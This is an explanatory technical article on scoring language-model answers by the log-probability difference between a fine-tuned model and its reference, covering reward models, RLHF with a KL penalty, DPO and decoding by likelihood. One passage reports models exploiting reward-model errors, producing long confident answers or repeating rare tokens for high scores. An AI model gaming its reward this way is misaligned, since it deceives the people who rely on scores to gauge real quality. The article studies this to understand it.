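# Log-probability differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model as a reward

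## Probabilities, preferences and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, so the same answer can be far more likely under a chat assistant than under the base model it was trained from. The log-ratio measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered an answer's probability. It is the logarithm of that probability under the fine-tuned model minus the logarithm under the base model. Researchers use the log-ratio as a reward, meaning a score of how good the answer is. They rank candidate answers by it, steer a model's output with it, and train other models to produce answers that score higher on it.

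Such scores usually come from a separate reward model, which learns from human judgements to grade answers. That requires an extra training run and another large network in memory, whereas a developer who has fine-tuned a model already has the two models needed to compute the log-ratio. It is much less obvious that the log-ratio measures the same thing as a reward model, because a probability describes how likely a text is, while a reward should describe how useful the text is to somebody.

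### Scoring one answer with two models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers, one of which ends the text. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which the model has read "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws the end marker.

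The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication: the first token's probability given the prompt, times the second token's probability given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. A few hundred factors below one make an absurdly small number, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

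No probability exceeds one, so no term in this sum is above zero. Adding tokens to an answer can therefore never raise its log-probability.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "It is Paris", which is four tokens including the end marker. We score the answer with a base model, which was trained only to predict text, and a fine-tuned model, which is the same network after further training to answer questions. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

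| Token | Probability, base | Probability, fine-tuned | Log-probability, base | Log-probability, fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.02 | 0.20 | −3.91 | −1.61 | +2.30 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.11 | +0.69 |
| end marker | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.30 | −0.22 | +2.08 |
| Whole answer | 0.00054 | 0.072 | −7.52 | −2.63 | +4.89 |

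The log-ratio is 4.89, so the fine-tuned model is about 133 times as likely as the base model to produce this answer. The first and last tokens contribute 4.38 of the 4.89, because in this example fine-tuning mostly taught the model to begin an answer and then stop. The word "Paris" contributes very little because the base model already gave it a decent probability.

If "Lyon" replaces "Paris", with a probability of 0.01 under the base model and 0.001 under the fine-tuned one, and the other rows stay the same, the third difference becomes −2.30 and the log-ratio falls to 1.90. The log-ratio is still positive even though the answer is false, so a log-ratio on its own is hard to interpret. But comparing the two answers to the same question ranks them correctly, with the "Paris" answer scoring 2.99 higher.

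### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a base model on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token, so it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on training models from human feedback, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators, a list of dated news items and fragments of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

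The first step from one to the other is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the log-probability of those answers. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but it is usually applied only to the tokens of the answer, so that the model does not also learn to predict the user's questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, with about 13,000 training prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. After one pass over the demonstrations, the model was already overfitting and had begun to assign lower log-probability to held-out demonstrations. OpenAI trained it for sixteen passes anyway, because the additional training improved human ratings of its answers.

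A demonstration shows the model one good answer but doesn't show which answers are bad. The second step is therefore to fine-tune on preferences, which people give by comparing answers written by models. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these judgements to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the smaller model was almost certainly no better at predicting internet text.

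"Fine-tuned model" can mean the product of either training step, so the log-ratio depends on which earlier model's log-probabilities one subtracts. This earlier model, called the reference model, may be the base model or the checkpoint from which the latest round of training began, which is often a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

### How comparisons become a score

Training on preferences usually goes by way of a number for each answer, and labelers supply only verdicts of the form "this one is better than that one". The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a reward r, and the formula becomes

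P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Only the difference between the rewards enters. Add ten points to every answer to a given prompt and the predicted preferences stay exactly as they were. Comparisons of this kind cannot reveal whether all the answers to a question are good or all of them are dreadful, and the reward has no natural zero. (Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one. They shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.)

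The formula also assumes that each answer's strength can be placed on a single scale, and it treats every disagreement as noise. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of their disagreement surely came from carelessness and some from differences in taste, but the Bradley-Terry model cannot separate the two. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems about right.

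An explicit reward model is a language model rebuilt to output such a reward. The developer takes a model that has already learned from demonstrations, removes the final layer that turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and attaches a small layer that turns the same state into a single number. In the usual design this layer works from the state at the last token, once the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. For every pair in the preference data, training then minimizes

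loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 and the pair changes the network very little. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13 and the change is much larger. Training on many thousands of pairs moves the scores towards values that make the labelers' choices probable.

Reward models overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues found that even a single pass over shuffled comparisons caused overfitting, because each answer appears in several pairs. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. Training for one pass is still customary, and *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from binary feedback, did so with its Bradley-Terry models to avoid overfitting. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and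 those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are roughly the rate at which one labeler's choice would have predicted another's.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once the developer has a reward model, they can use it for reinforcement learning. The language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

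A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a strong optimizer exploits its errors. The *RLHF Book* mentions models that learned to produce long, confident answers that were no more helpful, and others that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave those tokens high scores. It also describes a cleaner demonstration from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preference data in two, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against the first while tracking its score on the second. Both scores improved up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second, which is known as over-optimization.

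The source of the comparisons is a likely reason. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved answers from models trained only on demonstrations, so the reward model had to extrapolate to other kinds of text. The remedy is to keep the language model close to its reference model, which requires a measure of distance between the two.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

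KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of log P(x) − log Q(x), over samples x drawn from P.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, taken over samples from the first. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the log-ratio is −0.59 for heads and +1.61 for tails, and its average over tosses of the fair coin is 0.51. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the average never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence is not symmetric, since exchanging the two roles and averaging over tosses of the biased coin gives 0.37. For language models the outcomes are whole answers, and there are too many to list, so practitioners estimate the divergence from answers that the model in training has just generated.

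The objective of RLHF then becomes

average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ reference model),

where the constant β sets the price of moving away. For a single sampled answer this comes to the reward minus β times the log-ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation: the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls on each token in proportion to that token's own difference in log-probability. The price is often low. *RLBFF* tried 0.01 and 0.05 when it trained language models against its rewards and got the best results with 0.01. At that rate, and with the base model as reference, "It is Paris" would lose 0.05 points of reward. The bill grows when the model in training gives high probability to text that the reference model considers very unlikely, and repeated rare tokens are exactly that sort of text.

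*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that, besides over-optimization, the penalty helps to limit drift away from normal language and the loss of existing skills. The paper's experiments compare ways of implementing the penalty. When the log-ratio is subtracted from the reward, training follows the intended objective, and the runs on mathematics problems were stable. When the same log-ratio is placed directly in the loss and differentiated, its average gradient is zero, so on average the penalty does not move the model towards the reference model, and several runs became unstable.

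The reference model need not stay fixed either. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long training runs on reasoning problems, the penalty could come to dominate the loss until the model barely changed, so it periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. A log-ratio against such a reference measures only the change since the last replacement.

RLHF already uses the log-ratio as a penalty. Training under this objective should raise an answer's log-ratio only where the reward makes up for the penalty, which suggests that the finished model's log-ratios partly reflect the reward. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, use the term "implicit reward" for scores that come from generation probabilities, with no separate scoring layer. With the two log-ratios from the example as rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives "Paris"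 a 95% probability of beating "Lyon", although nobody has trained a reward model. Can the probabilities of two language models replace the separate scorer, and if so, for which models and which kinds of text?

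## How a ratio of two models' probabilities becomes a reward

RLHF trains a language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For any given reward, one model achieves the best trade-off, and a short formula gives its probabilities. Solving that formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the two models' probabilities, which is the argument for using the log-ratio as a score. The formula predates chat assistants, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made its inverse the basis of a training method.

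### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Write P(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the whole RLHF objective is an average over answers:

objective = Σ P(y) × [ r(y) − β log( P(y) / ref(y) ) ].

The sum runs over every possible answer. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

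objective = −β Σ P(y) log( P(y) / (ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) ).

This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the terms ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) added up to one. They usually don't, so we divide them by their sum, Z:

Z = Σ ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), P\*(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(P ‖ P\*). The first term does not depend on P, the model in training. The second is zero when P equals P\* and negative otherwise, so P\* maximizes the objective. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that they sum to one.

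Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × [ log P\*(y) − log ref(y) ] + β log Z.

The term in brackets is the log-ratio. Z is a sum over all possible answers, and there are far too many to compute it exactly for a real language model. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's.

Here is the calculation for a prompt with only three possible answers and β = 1.

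| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Best model's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | +0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, which is about 2.79, so log Z is about 1.03. Each log-ratio is 1.03 below the reward, so neighbouring answers differ by 1 in both columns. B has a positive reward but a slightly negative log-ratio, because fine-tuning makes an answer more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z.

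The best model has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. A model that always gave answer C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39.

### What the inversion assumes

The formula recovers the reward from the best possible model, but real training stops short of that model, and one that scores close to the maximum can still rank answers wrongly. Suppose training ends with probabilities of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.54 for the three answers. This model scores 0.96 out of a possible 1.03, but its log-ratios are −0.51, −0.63 and +0.99, which wrongly puts A above B. The objective weights each error by how often the model gives the answer, so a large error on an uncommon answer lowers the score only slightly.

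The log-ratio becomes less reliable as answers become rarer. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the worse one by e^20, or about 485 million. A model trained that far would almost never generate the worse answer, so reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model has just generated, would almost never correct that answer's probability directly. A comparison between two bad answers then depends on how the network happens to generalize. The reference model's probabilities for rare answers can be wrong too. If it gives an answer a probability of one in a billion when one in ten million would be right, the log-ratio changes by 4.6, and hardly anything in the reference model's own training would have penalized the mistake. A probability of exactly zero would leave the log-ratio undefined.

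The reference model must also be the one used in training. Suppose the reference probabilities in the table come from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, but the log-probabilities subtracted are the base model's. If the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, their log-ratios become −1.36, +1.07 and +0.97. B now scores higher than C because fine-tuning on demonstrations had already tripled B's probability, and the log-ratio includes that increase.

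An unknown β is a smaller problem. The value of β doesn't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, only the size of the gaps between their rewards. That size matters when someone converts the gaps into probabilities or adds the log-ratio to another reward. For example, the 95% probability of "It is Paris" beating "It is Lyon" assumes β = 1. With β = 0.1, it would be 57%.

Comparing answers to different prompts is a worse mistake, because each prompt has its own Z. Adding 10 to all three rewards in the table changes neither the best model nor the log-ratios. An answer with a reward of 10 to one prompt could therefore have a log-ratio of −1.03, while an answer with a reward of 2 to another has a log-ratio of +0.97. The derivation does not support sorting a whole dataset of questions and answers by log-ratio.

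### Every pair of models fits some reward

The derivation starts with a reward and ends with a model, but one can also start with two models, even if neither was trained on a reward. For any P and ref that give every answer some probability, we can define the reward r(y) as β log(P(y) / ref(y)). Then ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) equals P(y), so Z is 1 and the best model for this reward is P.

So every fine-tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio, whether or not anyone wants what that log-ratio rewards. For example, a model fine-tuned on insults is optimal for a reward that favours insults, and one fine-tuned on answers to the wrong questions is optimal for a reward that favours such answers.

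Rafailov and colleagues proved a result in the other direction, from rewards to models. They treat two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to β times the log-ratio of some model to the given reference model. So if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices, a developer loses no generality by using log-ratios to represent the reward behind them. The theorem doesn't establish that the developer's own model has the right log-ratio, and checking this requires human judgements of answers that were not in the training data.

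Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and a log-ratio is only one way to attempt it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of an RLHF-trained model as expert behaviour and fits a small scoring layer on top of the base network. Its loss adds a heavier penalty when a toxic output scores above a non-toxic one. Unlike the log-ratio, the fitted reward therefore depends on an outside judgement about which outputs are toxic.

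### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) brings in people's judgements by training the log-ratio on them. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Rafailov and colleagues put the inverted formula into it and Z cancelled:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × log-ratio(A) − β × log-ratio(B) ).

Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × log-ratio(preferred answer) − β × log-ratio(rejected answer) ).

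This is the loss used to train an explicit reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model and doesn't have to generate answers during training.

At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. One term of the gradient pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and another pushes the rejected answer's down, though their combined effect can still lower both. Both terms have the same weight, which is larger the worse the implicit reward ranks the pair. The weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 points of implicit reward, and rises to 0.95 if it trails by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. With the weight, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling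 sentiment, summarizing posts and holding dialogues, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In DPO, the assumptions hold by construction, because the model is always optimal for its current implicit reward and the loss specifies both the reference model and β. That implicit reward may still not match people's preferences, since the loss constrains only the differences in reward between answers that somebody compared.

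Ideally, the reference model generates the answers being compared, but public preference datasets often contain answers from models the developer doesn't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to whatever produced the data.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, because the loss requires only that the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios grow. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −14 during training, while the rejected answer's falls from −11 to −25. The log-ratios are now −4 and −14. With β at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model is about 55 times less likely to give the preferred answer.

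*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities sum to one, so other answers must have gained what the preferred answer lost. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with a single token as the answer. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The probability shifted to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and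 "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

This happens because of the network's geometry. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its internal state with that token's vector. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes what they share, including much of what encodes their negative meaning. The remaining direction can point towards unrelated tokens or tokens with the opposite meaning.

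For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They add up the states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 comparisons chosen by this score. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with more similar pairs, and gained some where the pairs were least similar. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict these changes.

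The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts in these experiments, both answers were refusals, so the pairs were very similar. After DPO, the share of prompts the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant to teach it to refuse. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is probably often benign in ordinary instruction training, since DPO has improved many models.

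When the log-ratio is used as a reward, answers that gain probability in training are a concern, because they can rank highly even if they were never compared with other answers. In the OLMo example, "No" has a negative log-ratio after training and "Yes" has a positive one. The implicit reward still ranks "No" above "Never", as the data require. But it also ranks "Yes" above both, although the data include no comparisons with "Yes".

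Some decline follows from arithmetic alone. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note that the average log-ratio over samples from the reference model equals −KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned), which can't be positive. In the three-answer example it is −0.33. If the developer has first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, they resemble the model's samples, so their log-ratio should fall on average. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell after this initial fine-tuning, but the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero without it. The initial fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in base models that hadn't gone through it.

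### Rewards for single tokens

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so each term is sometimes read as that token's reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) uses "reward" this way. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) treats the terms as the best estimate of a token-level reward, assuming that an answer's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards.

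*From r to Q* gives a more careful reading. For a model that is optimal under the KL penalty,

β × token's log-ratio = token's reward + V(after the token) − V(before the token).

V is the best value the model can expect from a given point in the text, counting future reward minus future penalty. A token's log-ratio measures its advantage, which in reinforcement learning is the gain from an action over what the situation was already worth.

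The three answers from the table show the difference. Let each have two tokens, with the whole reward arriving at the second. A and B begin with the same token. C begins with a different one, after which its second token is certain. Splitting the probabilities accordingly gives these log-ratios:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.53 | −0.50 | −1.03 |
| B | −0.53 | +0.50 | −0.03 |
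| C | +0.97 | 0.00 | +0.97 |

C receives its reward of 2 at the second token, but that token's log-ratio is zero. The expected value was 1.03 before the first token, and choosing C's first token made the reward of 2 certain, so the whole improvement appears in the first token's log-ratio. The second token's zero therefore doesn't mean that the token was worthless.

Comparisons of whole answers can't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. For any function of the text so far that equals zero at the end of every answer, we can add its change at each token to that token's reward. This changes an answer's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the preferences and the best model stay the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping. The advantage is one of many token-level rewards that fit the same comparisons.

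Advantages can still help locate errors in an answer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the position from entry-level to management. The token log-ratios of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model was trained only on judgments of whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues give only a few such examples and call for larger studies.

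### Log-ratios from imitation

Many fine-tuned models are trained only on demonstrations, without comparisons or rewards, so it is less clear what their log-ratio measures.

Suppose the base model accurately describes general text and the fine-tuned model accurately describes the demonstrators' writing. If an answer is equally likely to come from either source before we read it, the probability that it came from the demonstrators is σ(log-ratio). Statisticians call a decision based on this log-ratio a likelihood-ratio test. In our invented example, "It is Paris" has a log-ratio of 4.89, which gives a 99% probability that it came from the demonstrators. "It is Lyon" has a log-ratio of 1.90, which gives 87%. A false answer written in the demonstrators' style can still get a high probability, because tone, format and stopping promptly all count as evidence about who wrote it.

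Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of learning an implicit reward, the same kind that DPO learns. They start with the goal of bringing the model's behaviour close to the demonstrators', with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They rewrite this as a search for a reward, where each candidate reward has its own best model. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty lets them replace the reward with the log-ratio of that model's probabilities to the base model's. If they measure closeness by total variation (half the summed absolute difference between two distributions), the objective reduces to raising the log-probability of the demonstrations, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

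This argument depends heavily on two steps. The first assumes that the initial model is already optimal for some initial reward. Every model is, so the assumption adds no information about what people want. The second uses total variation to measure closeness. Each measure of closeness enters the rewritten problem through a companion function, its conjugate, and Wang and colleagues take the conjugate of total variation to be the identity. That is true only for arguments between −½ and ½, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain the implicit reward to that range. Without the limit, the identity is the conjugate of a measure that is zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others. The goal is then to copy the demonstrators exactly, and the KL penalty has no effect on that goal.

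Wang and colleagues point out that the penalty drops out, because the reference model's log-probability enters their final objective only as a constant and so has no effect on the gradient. This weakens the analogy with DPO, whose loss depends on the reference model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations has the same loss whichever model's log-probabilities one later subtracts.

The paper's experiments mostly test a different consequence: if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit how far the model moves from its base, smaller training steps should help. Cutting the learning rate of the demonstration stage from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B raised its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 15.6% to 21.5% after a later round of DPO. This doesn't show that a log-ratio from imitation ranks answers as people would. A smaller but more relevant finding is that, during fine-tuning on demonstrations,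 checkpoints whose log-ratios fitted a set of annotated comparisons better also tended to do better on the benchmark. However, this doesn't establish how often such a log-ratio picks the better of two answers.

The two readings agree if the demonstrators behave like the best model under a KL penalty, writing each answer with the base model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). The log-ratio then recovers their reward. Contractors who write model answers are unlikely to behave this way, because they follow instructions about format and tone, and their answers differ from web text in many ways unrelated to quality. Demonstrations also leave out the bad answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a general difficulty of learning from a fixed set of behaviour, since the learner cannot explore what the expert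 did not do. For a model trained only by imitation, the likelihood-ratio reading is safer because it requires only that the two models describe their sources well.

### Rewards from a single model

Some recent papers drop the reference model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call endogenous. They show that the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities, solve a standard problem in inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is to find a function that gives the expected total future reward for each possible next token, and that makes the expert's behaviour as probable as possible when tokens are chosen according to it. Next-token training maximizes the probability of the training text, which is the expert's behaviour here, so the two problems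 have the same solutions.

From the logits they derive a reward for each token, and over a whole answer the intermediate terms cancel:

endogenous reward = α × log-probability of the answer + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The endogenous reward uses the constant α in place of β and subtracts no reference-model term, so it ranks answers to the same prompt by log-probability alone. In the three-answer example, applying it to the reference model puts A first and C last, the reverse of the true order. Applying it to the best model gives the correct order but puts C only 1.08 ahead of A, when the true lead is 2. The 0.92 difference is A's lead over C under the reference model, which a log-ratio would have subtracted.

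The endogenous reward can also be seen as a log-ratio whose reference model gives every token the same probability. Li and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which amounts to a KL penalty against this uniform model. They pad all answers to one length, so the uniform model gives every answer the same log-probability and leaves the ranking unchanged. Unlike a base model, it therefore removes none of the advantage that common words and familiar phrasing already had before fine-tuning.

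Li and colleagues acknowledge that no one can identify the true reward even with complete knowledge of an expert's behaviour, so they prove a result about comparisons instead. If the expert is optimal for the true reward with the variety bonus, the preference probabilities from the endogenous reward are off by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability on any token in any context. For an answer of 500 tokens, with α at 1 and ε at only 0.01, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. However, they also report experiments in which the endogenous reward could surpass reward models trained on human comparisons.

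Li and colleagues' formula also covers asking a model whether a given answer to a question is correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. They count this as a special case because "Yes" is then the text being scored. But the probability of a verdict on an answer may be informative when the probability of the answer itself is not, so good results from scoring verdicts are not evidence that scoring answers works.

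*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument about logits and concludes that pretraining builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data, but the mathematics involves no notion of logic. The logits also do not determine a unique reward for each token, because adding a constant to all of them at one position changes the token rewards derived from them without changing the probabilities. Over a whole answer, these constants cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so the total reward ranks answers to the same prompt by how probable they are. For a model trained only on web text, the expert in the theory is the web, and the answer that such text makes most likely gets the highest reward.

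## Why likely text is not the same as good text

Researchers in machine translation and story generation found that the most probable outputs of earlier models were often terrible. Ranking answers by log-probability alone can therefore favor bad answers. A log-ratio removes part of this problem by subtracting the base model's log-probability.

### Minimum Bayes risk

The likelihood of an answer is the probability a model gives it after reading the prompt. Its utility is how good it is for the person or purpose it serves. Decision theory keeps the two in separate functions, and Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, apply this to translation with a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to a translation y, and u(y, h) for the value of choosing the candidate h if y is the right translation. The rule picks the candidate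 with the highest

expected utility(h) = Σ p(y) × u(y, h),

where the sum runs over all possible translations y. The model supplies the weights and u supplies the values.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.28 to an empty output and 0.24 to each of three wordings of the same correct translation. Let the utility u between two outputs be 1 if they match exactly, 0.8 if they are different wordings of the translation, and 0 if only one is empty. The empty output then has an expected utility of 0.28, and each wording has 0.62. The empty output is the most likely single output, but the three translations together have 72% of the probability.

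Now let the utility u be 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Each candidate's expected utility is then its own probability, and the empty output scores highest. Eikema and Aziz point out that picking the most probable translation is minimum Bayes risk decoding with this utility. Choosing by likelihood therefore means using a utility function that gives a good paraphrase the same value as gibberish.

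Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples from the model, scored each against the others, and kept the one with the best average. Their utility was METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Averaged over six translation directions, minimum Bayes risk scored 30.2 on held-out text from the training domain and 28.8 on separate test sets. Beam search, the usual way to look for the most probable translation, scored 29.4 and 28.6. Using METEOR both to choose translations and to grade them somewhat favours minimum Bayes risk, but beam search still scored higher on the English-German test sets, 37.1 to 34.4.

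### The likelihood trap

Beam search builds translations one token at a time and keeps only a few of the most probable partial ones, so it can miss the most probable translation overall. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find it. Adding tokens never raises a translation's log-probability, so the search could drop any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far.

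A search for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences returned an empty translation for 51.8% of them. The most probable translations scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

Most of this failure came from a bias towards short outputs. On a subset of the sentences, dividing each log-probability by the translation's length raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 that beam search reached without any correction.

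A model's most probable output can still be rare. Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in their held-out data. The samples included an empty translation for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only one. For more than a third of the sentences translated from English to German, all 1,000 samples were different. When a model spreads its probability over so many outputs, the most likely one is very weak evidence of what the model has learned.

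In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) controlled for length by having GPT-2 continue prompts by exactly 30 tokens. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate continuations with very different log-probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, or a typical probability of 0.14 per token, and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. For a prompt about phone menus, a continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was sensible, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces such text. Searching for high likelihood, or training a model to reach it, pushes the output toward that range.

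A biased coin shows why the most probable text can be odd. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are so many mixed sequences that getting 100 heads is extremely unlikely.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that the same holds for language. They measure a text's information content as its negative log-probability, and suggest that people find text natural when this is close to the model's entropy, the average for its samples. In tests on stories and news summaries, human-written texts and the outputs that people rated highest fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did. Poorly rated outputs tended to contain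 much less information, and dividing by length didn't change the pattern. They treat human-like text as necessary but not sufficient for good text, which is surely right, since a false sentence can contain the usual amount of information.

All of these results concern the probability of a text under a single model, and they come from translation systems and text generators built before 2023. They show that likelihood is a bad thing to maximize, but by themselves they aren't evidence against the log-ratio.

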